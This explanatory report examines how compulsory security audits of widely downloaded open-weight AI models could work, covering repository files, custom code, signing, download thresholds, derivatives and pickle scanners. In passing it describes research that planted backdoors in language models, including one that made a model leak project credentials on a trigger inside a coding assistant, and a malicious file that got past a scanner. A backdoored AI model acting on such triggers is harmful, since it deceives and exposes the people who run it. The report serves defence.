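# Mandatory third-party security audits of widely downloaded open AI models

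## What an open AI model consists of and what an audit would examine

An open-weight model is an AI model whose weights anyone can download. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training and that determine its behaviour. The developer may also publish the training data and code. Users download the model from a host, a platform that stores and distributes models. The best-known host, Hugging Face, carries more than two million. Users then run the model on their own computer or a rented one, out of the developer's reach. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), a report by the US government's telecommunications agency, notes that a developer cannot take back released weights, and that people who have a copy can keep sharing it even if a host deletes the weights.

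Compulsory auditing is one possible response. In its simplest form, an independent party would have to examine any model that passes some level of use and publish a result. NTIA suggested compelling audits "if appropriate" for powerful models, both open and closed. It is not obvious what the examiner would have to look at, because a model is distributed as a repository, a set of files published under one model name, and the weights are only one part of it.

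### The files in a repository

Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a large but otherwise fairly ordinary open model. A user who downloads its Hugging Face repository gets files for the computer to use and some material meant only for people: a licence, a logo, a demonstration video, and a 627-line model card in which Moonshot describes the model and its test scores.

The weights fill 64 files, totaling 595.2 GB, in safetensors, a format designed to hold only numbers and a description of them. Each file has a published hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's contents that changes if any part of the file changes. A Hugging Face user looking for the cause of garbled output checked all 64 files against their hashes, and every one matched.

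These files do nothing on their own. *Hugging Face Model Repositories* (jifengwu2k, 2026) explains that the names attached to the blocks of numbers are only conventions until a program interprets them. That program starts with the configuration file, config.json, which holds settings such as the number of layers (61 in Kimi K2.6) and names the type of model. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading and running models, looks up the type among the designs it already contains. If it finds a match, the user's installed copy of Transformers supplies the code that defines the model, and the repository supplies only settings and numbers.

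If there is no match, the configuration file can point to custom code, meaning Python files in the repository itself. The copy of Kimi K2.6 has at least five such files, totalling 1,121 lines, which handle configuration and prepare images and video. A related repository, Hugging Face's *Kimi K2.7 Code*, also has two files of modelling code, at 78.6 kB and 53 kB. A competent reviewer could read all of this code, but nobody can read 595 GB of numbers, which is much of the reason models are difficult to audit.

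The tokenizer cuts text into pieces, called tokens, and gives each a number. Kimi K2.6's tokenizer has 163,584 ordinary entries and 256 special ones, according to Baseten's *Kimi-K2.6 fast tokenizer (no custom code)*. Baseten, a company that runs models for customers, converted Moonshot's tokenizer into a form that loads without custom code, because some benchmarking tools cannot enable such code. It found that the converted tokenizer gave identical output on its test samples. At least some custom code is therefore avoidable, and an auditor could reasonably ask a developer why it is there.

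The next component is the chat template, a small script that turns a conversation into the text the model reads, with markers to show who is speaking. Kimi K2.6's template is 112 lines long. Hugging Face's *Chat templates* warns that two models may expect different markers even when their developers started from the same base model, so a template has to match its model. Not every developer supplies one. On the page for Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3*, an outside contributor pointed out that the newer model had no template and that its format was in a Python file, which users could reach only by allowing custom code. Within hours of the release, someone else had uploaded an unofficial template, but the contributor's tests found that it did not reproduce the format exactly for conversations involving tools. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, also distributes a Python script for formatting conversations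 with its V3.2 model.

The last item is a list of the model's dependencies, the software libraries it needs in order to load or run. Their code is stored outside the repository, so an auditor who examined only the repository would miss most of the code that runs. QuantTrio's *DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp-AWQ*, a compressed copy of a DeepSeek model, has a 70-byte list that names five libraries and fixes the version of one. For the other four, the user gets whatever version the installer picks that day or finds already on the machine. Serving a model to many users requires more software. vLLM's *DeepSeek V3.2*, a guide to running that model in the serving program vLLM, specifies minimum versions of vLLM, Python and Nvidia's CUDA software and recommends a further library installed directly from GitHub.

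### From download to first answer

With the Transformers library, roughly the following happens on the user's computer:

1. The library downloads the files. Unless the user asks for a particular version, it takes whatever the repository's main branch contains at that moment.
2. It reads the configuration file and chooses the code that defines the model. If that code is in the repository and the user has allowed it, the code runs now.
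3. It builds the model and fills in the weights. Hugging Face's *Loading models* breaks this down into creating a model with random weights, loading the trained ones, and putting them in place. If the weights are in pickle, an older Python format whose files can run code when loaded, this step can run code too.
4. The user types a question. The chat template wraps it in markers and the tokenizer converts it to numbers.
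5. Those numbers pass through the weights, which yield one token at a time, and the tokenizer turns the tokens back into text.

A malicious file can therefore do damage before the user types anything. A backdoor in the weights can act only when the model generates text, and only through that text. It can still cause harm, because many users now connect models to tools that carry out what the model writes.

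A setting called trust_remote_code allows custom code to run. It is off by default, and Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* tells users to turn it on only for repositories they trust and whose code they have read. But the instructions people copy often turn it on, including the vLLM guide's start command for DeepSeek V3.2 and the sample code on the Kimi K3 page. It is unclear how many users read the code first.

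The exposure also depends on whether the user's software runs the repository's Python. Many programs for running models take only the configuration, weights and tokenizer from the repository, as jifengwu2k describes, and rely on their own code for a fixed list of model types. Hugging Face has since added built-in support for the Kimi K2.5 family to Transformers.

### Three kinds of flaw

An auditor would first look for files or code that attack the user's computer. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* demonstrates this with a harmless pickle file that prints a taunt when loaded, then returns the data the user expected. Real attackers have hidden executable payloads in model files, according to security researchers at F5 Labs, whose findings appear in Help Net Security's *With open-weight AI, more of the security burden falls on enterprises*.

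A vulnerable dependency can put users at risk even when no file in the model's repository is malicious or has been tampered with. For example, if one of the four libraries that QuantTrio's list does not pin to a specific version turns out to have a security hole, anyone who follows the list and gets the affected version will have that hole on their machine.

A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model that appears only when a particular input, the trigger, is present. ProjectDiscovery, a security company, put one into Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, using a public dataset and a rented graphics processor. It then ran the model inside Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding assistant. When the trigger appeared, the model leaked the project's credentials, according to Help Net Security. A malware scanner would find no hostile code in such a case, because the backdoor is in the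 model's learned numbers.

Models whose refusals have been deliberately removed, so that they answer requests the original would have declined, are a misuse concern and differ from backdoored models, though people sometimes group the two together. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, counted more than 6,500 models on Hugging Face in July 2026 with tags such as "abliterated" or "uncensored". Hugging Face's content policy bans models designed for malicious hacking, and in October it took down a version of the open-weight model GLM-5.3 whose creator had marketed it for offensive cyber operations. Someone who downloads an uncensored model gets what its label describes, and any harm falls on other people, whereas a backdoor deceives the downloader. A model can be both uncensored and backdoored, but missing refusals are not evidence of a hidden trigger.

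### Where a flaw can come from

The right check depends on both the kind of flaw and how it arose. A stranger may upload a malicious model or a doctored copy of a good one. An attacker may take over a respected developer's account and swap the files. The original developer may be dishonest, or someone may have made a mistake.

| Source | Hostile file or code | Vulnerable dependency | Backdoor in the weights |
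|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious uploader | Malware scan; reading the code | Checking library versions against lists of known flaws | Comparing hashes with the original, if the upload poses as a copy; otherwise testing the weights |
| Hijacked account | Checking the signature; malware scan; reading what changed | Checking library versions; reading what changed | Checking the signature; comparing hashes with the earlier version |
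| Dishonest developer | Malware scan; reading the code | Checking library versions | Testing the weights; inspecting the training data, if the developer permits |
| Honest mistake | Reading the code; ordinary software tests | Checking library versions | Testing the weights, in case the developer unknowingly trained on poisoned data |

Signatures and hashes protect well against stolen accounts and altered copies. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists two-factor login and signed changes among the host's protections. A thief who has a developer's password but lacks the private signing key cannot produce a valid signature. Hash comparison also detects changes of any size. In an experiment that Help Net Security describes, Pillar Security and Fujitsu Research of Europe planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters. Ordinary use might never reveal a change that small, but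 comparing the file's hash with the original's would.

A hash check requires an original to compare with. A derivative, meaning a model made from another by further training, merging or compression, will differ from its parent for legitimate reasons, and comparing hashes cannot distinguish those changes from harmful ones.

Signature and hash checks do not protect against a dishonest developer, whose signature is genuine and whose files all match their hashes. Hugging Face likewise says that a signed change shows where a file came from but not whether it is safe. Reading the code still helps, but to look for a backdoor the auditor has to test the weights. The auditor usually cannot examine the training data because, according to F5 Labs, developers of open-weight models mostly do not disclose it. ProjectDiscovery's researchers thought that almost nothing a company runs today would detect a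 backdoor like theirs.

Honest mistakes are probably much more common. The contributor who examined Kimi K3 found that its prompt lists a "medium" effort setting that the accompanying code rejects, and that the code silently drops any message labeled "developer". A business that put its rules for the model in such a message would be running the model without them. DeepSeek had to correct an error in the demonstration code it published with V3.2-Exp. Malware scanners aren't designed to detect mistakes like these, so somebody has to read the code or test it to find them.

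### Scans, audits and capability evaluations

A scan is an automated check for known patterns, without an expert's review. Hugging Face already runs every file through a malware scanner each time a repository changes, as its *Malware Scanning* describes, and separately lists what each pickle file would import. Protect AI, an outside vendor, claims in *4M Models Scanned* that its own scanner has covered four million models. Hugging Face calls its pickle scan less than foolproof, says that it does not actively audit Python packages, and leaves responsibility with the user. For example, it displays the word "Safe" beside QuantTrio's list of libraries. That label is reasonable for the 70 bytes of text in the list, but it does not cover the five libraries named there.

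An audit is a scoped examination by independent experts that ends in a report and, usually, fixes. For Kimi K2.6, the auditors would have to choose one exact version, check the weight files against the developer's hashes, read the Python code and the chat template, and trace the libraries that a normal installation brings in. They would then have to load the model on an isolated machine, watch what it does, and test the weights for backdoors as far as current methods allow. In joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA tell companies to establish where a model came from before they test its behaviour, because behavioural testing cannot show that a file is the one the developer published.

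An evaluation of dangerous capabilities, unlike a security audit, measures how much a model could help somebody who wants to do harm. Stokel-Walker reports that when the AI company Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 in September 2026, the model developed successful exploits for known browser vulnerabilities in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of tests, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request. These results don't show whether GLM-5.3 is safe to load. A model could pass a thorough security audit and still be very useful to criminals, and a model too weak to help them could contain a file that steals passwords from whoever loads it. A law that requires an "audit" without defining the term would allow either examination, or just a scan and a certificate.

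### What the proposal leaves open

The one-sentence version of the rule settles very little. Anyone drafting it would have to answer at least these questions:

- Which models? Download counts are the obvious measure, but they have gaps: the page for Baseten's converted tokenizer carries a notice that its downloads are not tracked. It is also unclear whether an audit of Kimi K2.6 would cover a user's copy of it, or a compressed version.
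- Which checks, and how thorough? Reading a thousand lines of Python is a small job next to searching a trillion parameters for a trigger that nobody has described.
- What would an audit cost, and how often would somebody have to repeat it as the files and libraries change?
- At whose expense? The developer may be giving the model away, and the host may earn nothing from that particular download.
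- Who has the legal duty when the developer is abroad, or is only a username?
- What follows from a bad result, if thousands of people already have the files?

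## Which models, versions and copies to audit

A few models account for most downloads, so compulsory audits of a short list would cover a large share of them. In *Reading Hugging Face’s Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*, Friedman took the 3,000 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face on 9 July 2026 and calculated the share of their traffic that went to the top-ranked models. The last column below shows the gain in coverage per additional model.

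| Models audited | Share of the sample's downloads | Gain per extra model (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10 | 24.8% | 2.5 |
| Top 100 | 53.4% | 0.32 |
| Top 500 | 79.1% | 0.064 |
| Top 1,000 | 89.2% | 0.020 |

Auditing the 700th-ranked model adds, on average, less than a hundredth of the coverage that auditing a top-ten model does. Whatever an audit costs, there is a strong case for starting with the top-ranked models and only a weak one for going past the first thousand.

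These shares describe only the sample, which leaves out millions of less popular repositories, and only the previous 30 days. The absolute numbers are still useful for setting a threshold. Half of the 3,000 models had more than about 197,500 downloads in the month, so a threshold of 200,000 a month would cover roughly 1,500 models, and one of 71,000 would cover all 3,000.

Covering nearly all downloads would take a much longer list. The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a news summary of Hugging Face's *State of Open Models: Summer 2026 Observations* (August 2026), reports that 1.5% of the host's 2.96 million public repositories account for 99.2% of all downloads. That is about 44,000 repositories. theCUBE Research's *State of Open Models in 2026* gives the same percentages and adds that 85.6% of models have fewer than 200 all-time downloads. Auditors won't read the code in that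 many repositories, but automated scanning could cover them, and Hugging Face already does that.

A list of publishers to audit would be shorter than a list of models. An analysis on Hugging Face's blog found that the 50 most-downloaded publishers account for 80.22% of downloads. Checking how these publishers protect their accounts and sign their releases might be a good use of money, although it would not show what is in the models.

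Selecting models by downloads would also put few chatbots at the top of the list. Only one of Friedman's top ten, Alibaba's small Qwen3-0.6B, carried a tag for text generation. The leader, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, had 255.4 million downloads in 30 days, 9.1% of the sample. It is an embedding model, which turns a sentence into a list of numbers so that software can find other sentences with a similar meaning. Because it doesn't generate text, a backdoor in it could distort search results but could not leak a password in a reply. A hostile file in its repository would still be as dangerous as in any other. Large, well-known models rank much lower. According to theCUBE Research, Alibaba's Qwen family had about 55 times as many downloads in the first seven months of 2026 as Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2.6.

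### The 49.6% figure

The common claim that 200 models account for half of all downloads is wrong about the number of models. It appears in *State of Open Source on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face's spring review, which gives the top 200 models, or 0.01% of the total, a 49.6% share (Hugging Face, 2026). That percentage is actually the combined share of a much longer list of models.

It almost certainly comes from *Economies of Open Intelligence* by Longpre, Akiki and colleagues (2025), who used Hugging Face's internal download logs. They took every week from June 2020 to August 2025, 265 in all, listed the 200 models with the most downloads that week, and then pooled the lists. Because popular models stay near the top for months, the 53,000 places on those lists went to only 2,875 different models. Together these models accounted for 49.6% of downloads, so the top 200 alone must have accounted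 for less.

Even people who know the data can easily make this mistake. All four people who wrote the spring review also co-wrote the paper. But a legislator who relied on the review would budget for 200 audits when the figure describes more than fourteen times as many.

The pooled list also shows how fast the top of the ranking changes. The first week supplied 200 models, so the other 2,675 joined over the next 264 weeks, about ten a week. If the law had required an audit of every model in the weekly top 200, more than 500 new models a year would have needed one on average, not counting repeat audits.

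### Why a download count makes a poor threshold

Friedman's top 100 models have a larger share of downloads than Longpre and colleagues' 2,875, but the two figures cover different periods and use different counting rules, and Friedman's total leaves out every model below the 3,000th. Hugging Face's public counter records requests for certain files, such as the configuration file, and one machine can add to it many times a day. Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day and ignore models with fewer than 200 downloads in total. A model could therefore be over a legal limit by Hugging Face's count and well under it by Longpre and colleagues' method.

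A statute would have to say which method applies. The second is better, but it needs the host's internal logs, and Longpre and colleagues' own live dashboard uses the less precise public counts. Published totals also disagree. Alibaba claims more than three billion downloads of Qwen models in six months, according to Business Standard's *Alibaba's Qwen AI models cross 3 billion downloads, overtake Meta, Google*, while theCUBE Research puts the family at about two billion over seven months. Alibaba may be including downloads from other platforms. A company would presumably prefer the lower number if the count determined whether its model had to be audited.

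Some downloads are made by software rather than people. vLLM, the serving program described earlier, fetches a small model called OPT-125M whenever its automated tests run, and Longpre and colleagues say that hardly anyone uses that model. They think software of this kind explains why models from before 2023 have such high counts. The summer figures are consistent with this. According to The AI Wire, no model published in 2026 is in the top 25 by downloads, and 13 of the 25 date from 2022. theCUBE Research instead attributes the high counts of these old, small models to companies having built them into working products. Each explanation is probably true of some models, but a download log does not show which one applies.

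Raw download counts are a tolerable measure of exposure to a file that attacks the computer loading it, since the attack can hit even a test server whose output nobody reads. But they are a bad measure of exposure to a backdoor, which does harm only when somebody uses what the model produces.

Download counts are also easy to inflate, as whoever was behind a fake OpenAI repository appears to have done (discussed in the section on code shipped with models). The current motive is to look popular, but a legal threshold would add other reasons to manipulate counts. A developer could spread downloads of one model across several repositories to stay under the threshold, or a competitor could use a script to download a hobbyist's model until the hobbyist had to get an audit.

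Download counts can also understate a model's use, and this error is probably worse. In *The ATOM Report*, which tracks about 1,500 open language models, Lambert and Brand (2026) note that models are also available outside Hugging Face, for example on ModelScope, and that a large organisation may download a model once, store it internally and never touch the public copy again. Cloud services do the same for their customers. A student's test script that runs every night can therefore add more to the download count than a bank that offers a model to all its customers, even though the bank's use is generally a stronger reason for an audit.

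Finally, a download threshold triggers an audit late. Interest in an open model tends to peak almost immediately after release and lasts about six weeks on average, according to Hugging Face. If an audit starts only after a 30-day count and takes another month, most of the people who wanted the model will already have it when the report arrives. This hardly matters for old models like all-MiniLM-L6-v2, but it makes the audit much less useful for a much-anticipated release from a major developer. Lawmakers would do better to presume that such a model will be popular and require the audit before publication.

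### Other ways to choose

Longpre and colleagues correct for stale traffic by counting a download only if the model was less than a year old at the time. The resulting list is much closer to the models people are talking about. Among models created in the year to August 2025, DeepSeek-R1 comes first, with 2.8% of downloads. This measure is useful for noticing new models early, but it is a bad way to decide that old ones no longer matter. A rule built on it would exempt all-MiniLM-L6-v2, the most-downloaded model on the site, once that model was a year old.

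Lambert and Brand use a different correction, the Relative Adoption Metric, which compares a model's downloads with a target for models of similar size and age. Raw counts heavily favour small models, and those below 10 billion parameters account for about 75% of the downloads they track. On the relative measure, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Super reach roughly 17 to 20 times their targets, while DeepSeek V3.2 falls well below its own. A regulator worried about what large organisations run might find this more informative than a raw ranking, but it would be hard to explain to a developer why its model needs an audit when one with more downloads does not.

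The number of derivatives is more promising, because a flaw in a model that thousands of others start from could in principle reach all of them. Qwen has by far the most. Constellation Research quotes the summer report as counting 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 2.6 times Meta's total, with another 180 to 210 appearing every day. But the count depends heavily on definitions. Hugging Face's spring review found more than 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 including every model tagged Qwen, and Alibaba now claims more than 300,000. Uploaders supply the tag that names a parent, and they can omit or abuse it. Lambert and Brand attribute a jump in Qwen derivatives in June 2024 mostly to spam.

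Use in critical services is the measure that best matches the purpose of an audit, because a backdoor in a model that sorts emergency calls matters more than one in a model that ten thousand people tried once. But a host cannot see what a hospital or an electricity company does with a file after downloading it. Operators would have to report which models and versions they run, and somebody would have to keep the register. References in public code are a partial substitute, though frequent references don't always mean critical use. A study discussed below found that the flagged model that appeared most often in public code was one that Hugging Face made for testing software.

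A workable rule would probably use several of these measures. Raw download counts are good enough for choosing which repositories should have their files, code and libraries checked. The number of derivatives is a better guide to which weights deserve expensive testing, and operators' reports could add models that both counts miss. The regulator could then publish a dated list of the models selected, so that developers would know whether theirs were covered without having to watch a download count that anyone can manipulate.

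### Identifying the version that the auditor examined

A model's name is not enough to identify it, because the files behind the name can change at any time. An audit report needs at least the commit ID, which identifies one saved state of the repository, and the hash of every file in that state. It should also include a signature, which the developer creates with a private key that nobody else holds and anybody can check with the matching public key.

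Signing dozens of files one by one would be clumsy. The usual solution is a manifest, a list of all the files with their hashes, and a single signature on the manifest covers everything in it. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry body, has a project for signing models along these lines. With such a scheme, the user of an audited model would go through roughly these steps:

1. Take the repository name, the commit and the manifest from the audit report.
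2. Download that commit rather than the newest files, which the auditor may never have seen.
3. Have a program compute the hash of every file and compare it with the manifest. The program should also reject any file that the manifest does not list. Somebody who adds a new Python file to a repository leaves all the other hashes as they were.
4. Check the developer's signature on the manifest. The public key, or the identity it belongs to, has to come from somewhere other than the repository, such as the developer's own website. A thief who controls the repository could otherwise replace the files, the manifest and the key together.
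5. Check the auditor's signature on the report, and check that the auditor has not withdrawn it.
6. Load the model from the folder that passed, with further downloads switched off.

If all this succeeds, the user has exactly the files that the auditor examined. How much comfort that gives depends on the audit.

In joint guidance summarised by Help Net Security, Microsoft and NVIDIA advise companies to record the integrity of any unsigned model as an open risk. In a mandatory audit scheme, the auditor could partly make up for a missing signature by signing its own manifest of the files it examined. The manifest would identify those files but not who made them, which may be impossible to establish for an anonymous upload.

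Few programmers seem to check where a model came from before loading it. Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, studied how programmers use models that a scanner has flagged as unsafe. They took 1,156 Python files from 817 public code repositories, turned each into a graph of how data moves through the program, and searched the graphs for structures that recur around the flagged model's name. They found 195 distinct patterns, none of which included a hash check or any other test of the model's origin. Some programs did check a condition before loading the model, but it concerned practical matters, such as whether a copy was already on the disk. Because the method looks for common patterns, it could miss a few careful programmers, but it is unlikely to have missed a widespread habit.

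Ordinary software is better protected than models. Nguyen and colleagues note that package managers for Python and JavaScript can lock a dependency to a particular hash, and that tools such as Dependabot warn programmers when a library they use has a known flaw. They found nothing comparable for models, and a program can load one that a scanner has flagged without any warning. Publishing hashes in a PDF would therefore achieve very little unless the loading software checked them by default.

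Checking models against a list of audited manifests may be fairly easy. Nguyen and colleagues found that programs written with quite different AI libraries often call the same few functions to download and load a model. If the maintainers of those functions added the check, most users would benefit without doing anything.

### Changes that call for a new audit

Repositories change often, and most changes are harmless. If every corrected typing error in a model card set off a full audit, developers would stop correcting them. A sensible rule would tie the work to what changed:

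| What happened | What the auditor should redo |
|---|---|
| New model card, licence or image | Nothing beyond recording the new hashes |
| New Python code | Read the changes and run the new code on an isolated machine |
| New chat template, tokenizer or configuration | Read the changes and repeat the behavioural tests, since the model may now receive different input |
| Any change to the weights | Repeat the tests for backdoors |
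| New list of libraries, or a newly reported flaw in one | Check the libraries again |
| New signing key or new owner of the account | Confirm who now controls releases |
| A clearly better method for finding backdoors | Repeat the weight tests on models still in wide use |

Small changes to a model's weights should not be exempt from audits, because researchers have planted a backdoor by altering about 0.02% of a model's parameters. A reviewer can read a one-line change to code and see what it does, but can't do the same with a change to the weights, however small.

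Several of the events in the table can happen without any change to the repository. For example, someone may discover a vulnerability in a library a year after the audit, when the files still match their hashes. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend that companies monitor newly reported vulnerabilities, new variants of a model and changes to the repositories that distribute it. An audit report should therefore have an expiry date, at least for the part about libraries. The part about the weights could stay valid longer, perhaps for years if the model is old and its files no longer change.

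Security fixes need separate treatment. If a developer discovers a dangerous error in a popular model's code, users should get the correction that day. The law could allow the developer to publish the fix first and have the auditor review it within a few weeks. Until then, the new version would carry a notice that it had not been independently reviewed. A dishonest developer could exploit this delay, but forcing everyone to keep running code with a known security flaw seems worse.

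### One base model and its copies

Suppose an auditor examines Qwen3-0.6B, the text generator in Friedman's top ten, and finds nothing wrong. Within weeks, other people will have published dozens of models made from it. One is an identical copy on another host. Another is a compressed version in GGUF, a single-file format for running language models on personal computers. A company publishes a version fine-tuned (trained further) on its customer-service records, and a hobbyist publishes a merge, which combines the model's weights with those of another model.

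The identical copy is simple. If every hash matches, the whole audit applies, whoever uploaded the files. For the others, little of the clean result carries over:

| Finding on the original | Compressed copy in GGUF | Fine-tuned copy | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hostile files or code | Check the new file | Check every file whose hash has changed | Check the new files |
| Chat template is sound | Compare the template in the new file with the original | Carries over if the template is identical and the new training kept the format | Compare it with both parents' templates |
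| Libraries are up to date | Does not carry over, because different software runs the file | Carries over if the list and the installed versions are the same | Check again |
| No backdoor found in the weights | Repeat the conversion and compare, or test again | Test again | Test again, even if both parents passed |

The reason in each case is that the person who made the copy could have added something, which an audit of the original cannot rule out. Changes can also make a model less safe without anyone intending it. Microsoft and NVIDIA warn that fine-tuning, merging or compressing a model can weaken its built-in protections without making it worse at its tasks. theCUBE Research likewise advises companies to test compressed versions separately.

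Auditors should be quicker to extend a bad finding to derivatives than a good one. Suppose the auditor had instead found a backdoor in Qwen3-0.6B. Compression rounds the model's weights and fine-tuning changes them, and either might disable the backdoor, but nobody should count on it. The prudent rule is to treat every derivative as affected until somebody has tested it. A hostile file is easier to check for, because a derivative has the problem if it contains the same file, and a hash will show whether it does. A vulnerable library affects any copy that loads through the same version. It does not affect a GGUF copy that runs in a different program, though that program may have vulnerabilities of its own.

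The GGUF column matters a great deal because developers make very few of these files themselves. According to The AI Wire, Hugging Face counted 28,531 GGUF conversions of Qwen models, of which Qwen had published 54. Longpre and colleagues found that lmstudio-community, a group that repackages other developers' models for personal computers, had the most downloads of any publisher among models created in the year to August 2025. Its share was 16.4%, against 9.6% for DeepSeek and 4.6% for Qwen. An audit confined to official repositories would miss the files that a large share of people run.

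Plain compression is mechanical, so an auditor or a host with the original weights, the name and version of the conversion program, and the settings could run the conversion again and compare the hashes. If they match, the person who made the copy added nothing. This will not work for every conversion, since some programs use sample text to decide how to round and some may give slightly different results on different machines. A match also does not show that the compressed model behaves like the original. The method would still settle many routine cases cheaply and without an expert's time. As an alternative, theCUBE Research suggests that developers publish and sign their own compressed versions on release day. An auditor could then examine the popular sizes along with the original, and users would have less reason to download a stranger's copy.

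No such shortcut exists for fine-tuned copies. Repeating the training would require the same hardware and the data, which may be confidential, and even then the numbers would probably come out slightly different. A couple of hundred new Qwen derivatives appear each day, too many to test them all. The law can treat each derivative as a separate model and require an audit if it becomes popular enough. It could also credit derivatives' downloads to the base model, as Longpre and colleagues do in some of their analyses, so that a base model most people obtain through derivatives would still be on the list.

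### How far flagged models have spread

Nguyen and colleagues also measured what happens after a scanner flags a model. They took the 16,977 Hugging Face models that Protect AI's public database listed as unsafe in January 2026 and looked for them in four places.

| Where they looked | Flagged models found there | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| Public code on GitHub | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 mentions in 5,040 code repositories |
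| Code repositories that also publish software packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages, mostly ready-to-run container images |
| Derivatives on Hugging Face | 136 (0.8%) | 419 derivatives |
| Spaces, the web applications that Hugging Face hosts | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

The main example is lxyuan/distilbert-student, a small model that classifies the mood of a text. Protect AI flagged it for an unsafe pickle file. It has been downloaded more than 655,000 times, appears in 449 code repositories and 82 Spaces, and has 24 derivatives. Only four of the derivatives have moved to safetensors. The others kept the old format, and several have also set off pickle warnings. The public warning on the original evidently did little to stop people from building on it.

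A scanner's flag means only that a model matched a suspicious pattern, and a mention in code does not mean that anybody was harmed. The model with the most mentions, 976, is the Hugging Face test model referred to above. Nguyen and colleagues looked more closely at 289 flagged models in their code sample and found 553 places where a program loaded one in a way that could trigger its particular flaw, usually because the programmer had left out or switched off a protection, or had used a function without one. They note that not every case is exploitable. None of the 289 had been flagged for a backdoor, so the close analysis covers unsafe files and does not show how backdoors spread.

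Of the models Protect AI flagged, 3,765 list another model as their parent, and it had also flagged the parent in only 57 of those cases (1.5%). Of the 419 derivatives of flagged models, 43 (about 10%) were also flagged. Both figures are probably too low, since nobody had scanned most of the derivatives in the main example, and the same may be true of some parents. Even allowing for that, most of the problems that scanners find seem to enter when somebody makes a copy. A law that required audits only of the famous originals would miss those problems.

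## Model files that can run code when loaded

Protect AI flagged lxyuan/distilbert-student, the popular mood classifier, because of a pickle file. Pickle is Python's built-in format for serialisation, which means saving a program's data to a file so that it can be loaded again. Unlike most data formats, which only describe their contents, a pickle file holds instructions for rebuilding the data, and the loader carries them out one by one. Some of those instructions make the loader find a function on the user's machine and call it.

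### How a pickle file loads

Kellas, Li and colleagues (2025), in *PICKLEBALL*, give a harmless example. A machine-learning library has a type of object called Tensor, which is a block of numbers. Instead of copying the numbers into the pickle file, the library records the name of a function, read_weights_to_tensor, and the name of a second file that holds the numbers. When somebody loads the model, roughly this happens:

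1. The loader imports read_weights_to_tensor from the library and puts it on a stack, a pile of items waiting for use.
2. It puts the name of the second file on the stack.
3. It calls the function with that file name. The function reads the numbers and returns a finished Tensor, which takes their place on the stack.
4. It reaches a stop instruction and gives the user's program whatever is on top of the stack.

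The loader will call functions from outside machine-learning libraries, so an attacker can name one in the file that runs operating-system commands. The file can still return a working model, so the user may notice nothing. Researchers have found pickle files on Hugging Face that stole credentials or gave an outsider control of the machine.

Security researchers have publicly warned about pickle since 2011, but it can save almost any Python object, and PyTorch, the main library for building models, uses it. Kellas and colleagues found pickle files in about 45% of the 16,661 Hugging Face repositories that had at least 1,000 downloads a month in March 2025. Of the 100 most-downloaded models, 29 came only in pickle format. Many developers had added a safetensors version without removing the old pickle file. The share of repositories with pickle files may have fallen since then. Hugging Face's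 *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes safetensors as the default format on its site, but monthly downloads of pickle models were still rising in 2025, two and a half years after safetensors came out.

### Forbidden functions, permitted functions and tailored policies

The oldest defence is a list of forbidden functions. A scanner such as Protect AI's ModelScan reads the pickle file without running it and flags it if it calls any function on the list. ModelTracer, a research tool, instead runs the file and monitors it for a few suspicious operations.

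Since version 2.6, PyTorch has loaded model files in "weights-only" mode by default. This mode blocks any function that is not on PyTorch's short list of permitted functions.

PickleBall, Kellas and colleagues' tool, writes a separate list for each library. It reads the library's source code, starting from the type of model the user expects, and works out which types of object such a model can contain and which functions the loader needs to rebuild them. The loader then permits only those. If a file refers to anything else, PickleBall substitutes a dummy object and stops the program only if something tries to use it. Twelve models from flair, a language-processing library, loaded properly even though PickleBall's list for flair was incomplete.

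Kellas and colleagues tested all four tools on 84 malicious files and 252 harmless models, which they collected from 16 libraries.

| Tool | Malicious files caught (of 84) | Harmless models flagged or blocked (of 252) |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan (forbidden functions) | 75 (89.3%) | 16 (6.3%) |
| ModelTracer (forbidden operations) | 44 (52.4%) | 0 |
| PyTorch weights-only (permitted functions) | 84 (100%) | 95 (37.7%) |
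| PickleBall (list made for each library) | 84 (100%) | 51 (20.2%) |

The 16 false alarms for ModelScan come from the paper's table of results. One passage of its text says that ModelScan had none.

The scanners' true sensitivity (the share of malicious files that they flag) is probably lower than this test suggests. Earlier scanners had already found 82 of the 84 malicious files on Hugging Face, and Kellas and colleagues made the other two themselves, so the test included few files that no scanner had caught before. Attackers can also prepare for a known scanner. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) reports that the security firm got a malicious file into a Hugging Face test repository without detection. A scanner that relies on a list of forbidden functions misses any dangerous function that isn't on the list, and Python has so many functions that a complete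 list is hard to make.

A list of permitted functions has the opposite problem, because it blocks harmless models. The 95 harmless models that PyTorch's loader refused all came from four libraries: flair, PyAnnote for audio, and two versions of the image-recognition program YOLO. Kellas and colleagues also checked 1,426 popular repositories that contained only pickle models, and 219 of them (15.4%) had at least one file that PyTorch's loader would reject. People downloaded those 219 repositories 79.6 million times in a month. Flair's developers responded by turning off the protection in their own loading function, so their users now depend on scanners. Hugging Face's scanner warns about a popular flair model that Kellas and colleagues checked by hand and found harmless.

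PickleBall loaded 79.8% of the harmless models, compared with 62.3% for PyTorch's loader. Of PickleBall's 51 failures, 44 were YOLO models, mostly because YOLO libraries refer to the same piece of code by different names. It also blocked two speech models that PyTorch's loader accepts. Making a list takes about 14 seconds for a typical library, and enforcing it adds less than 3% to loading time on average. But Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand before PickleBall could analyse them.

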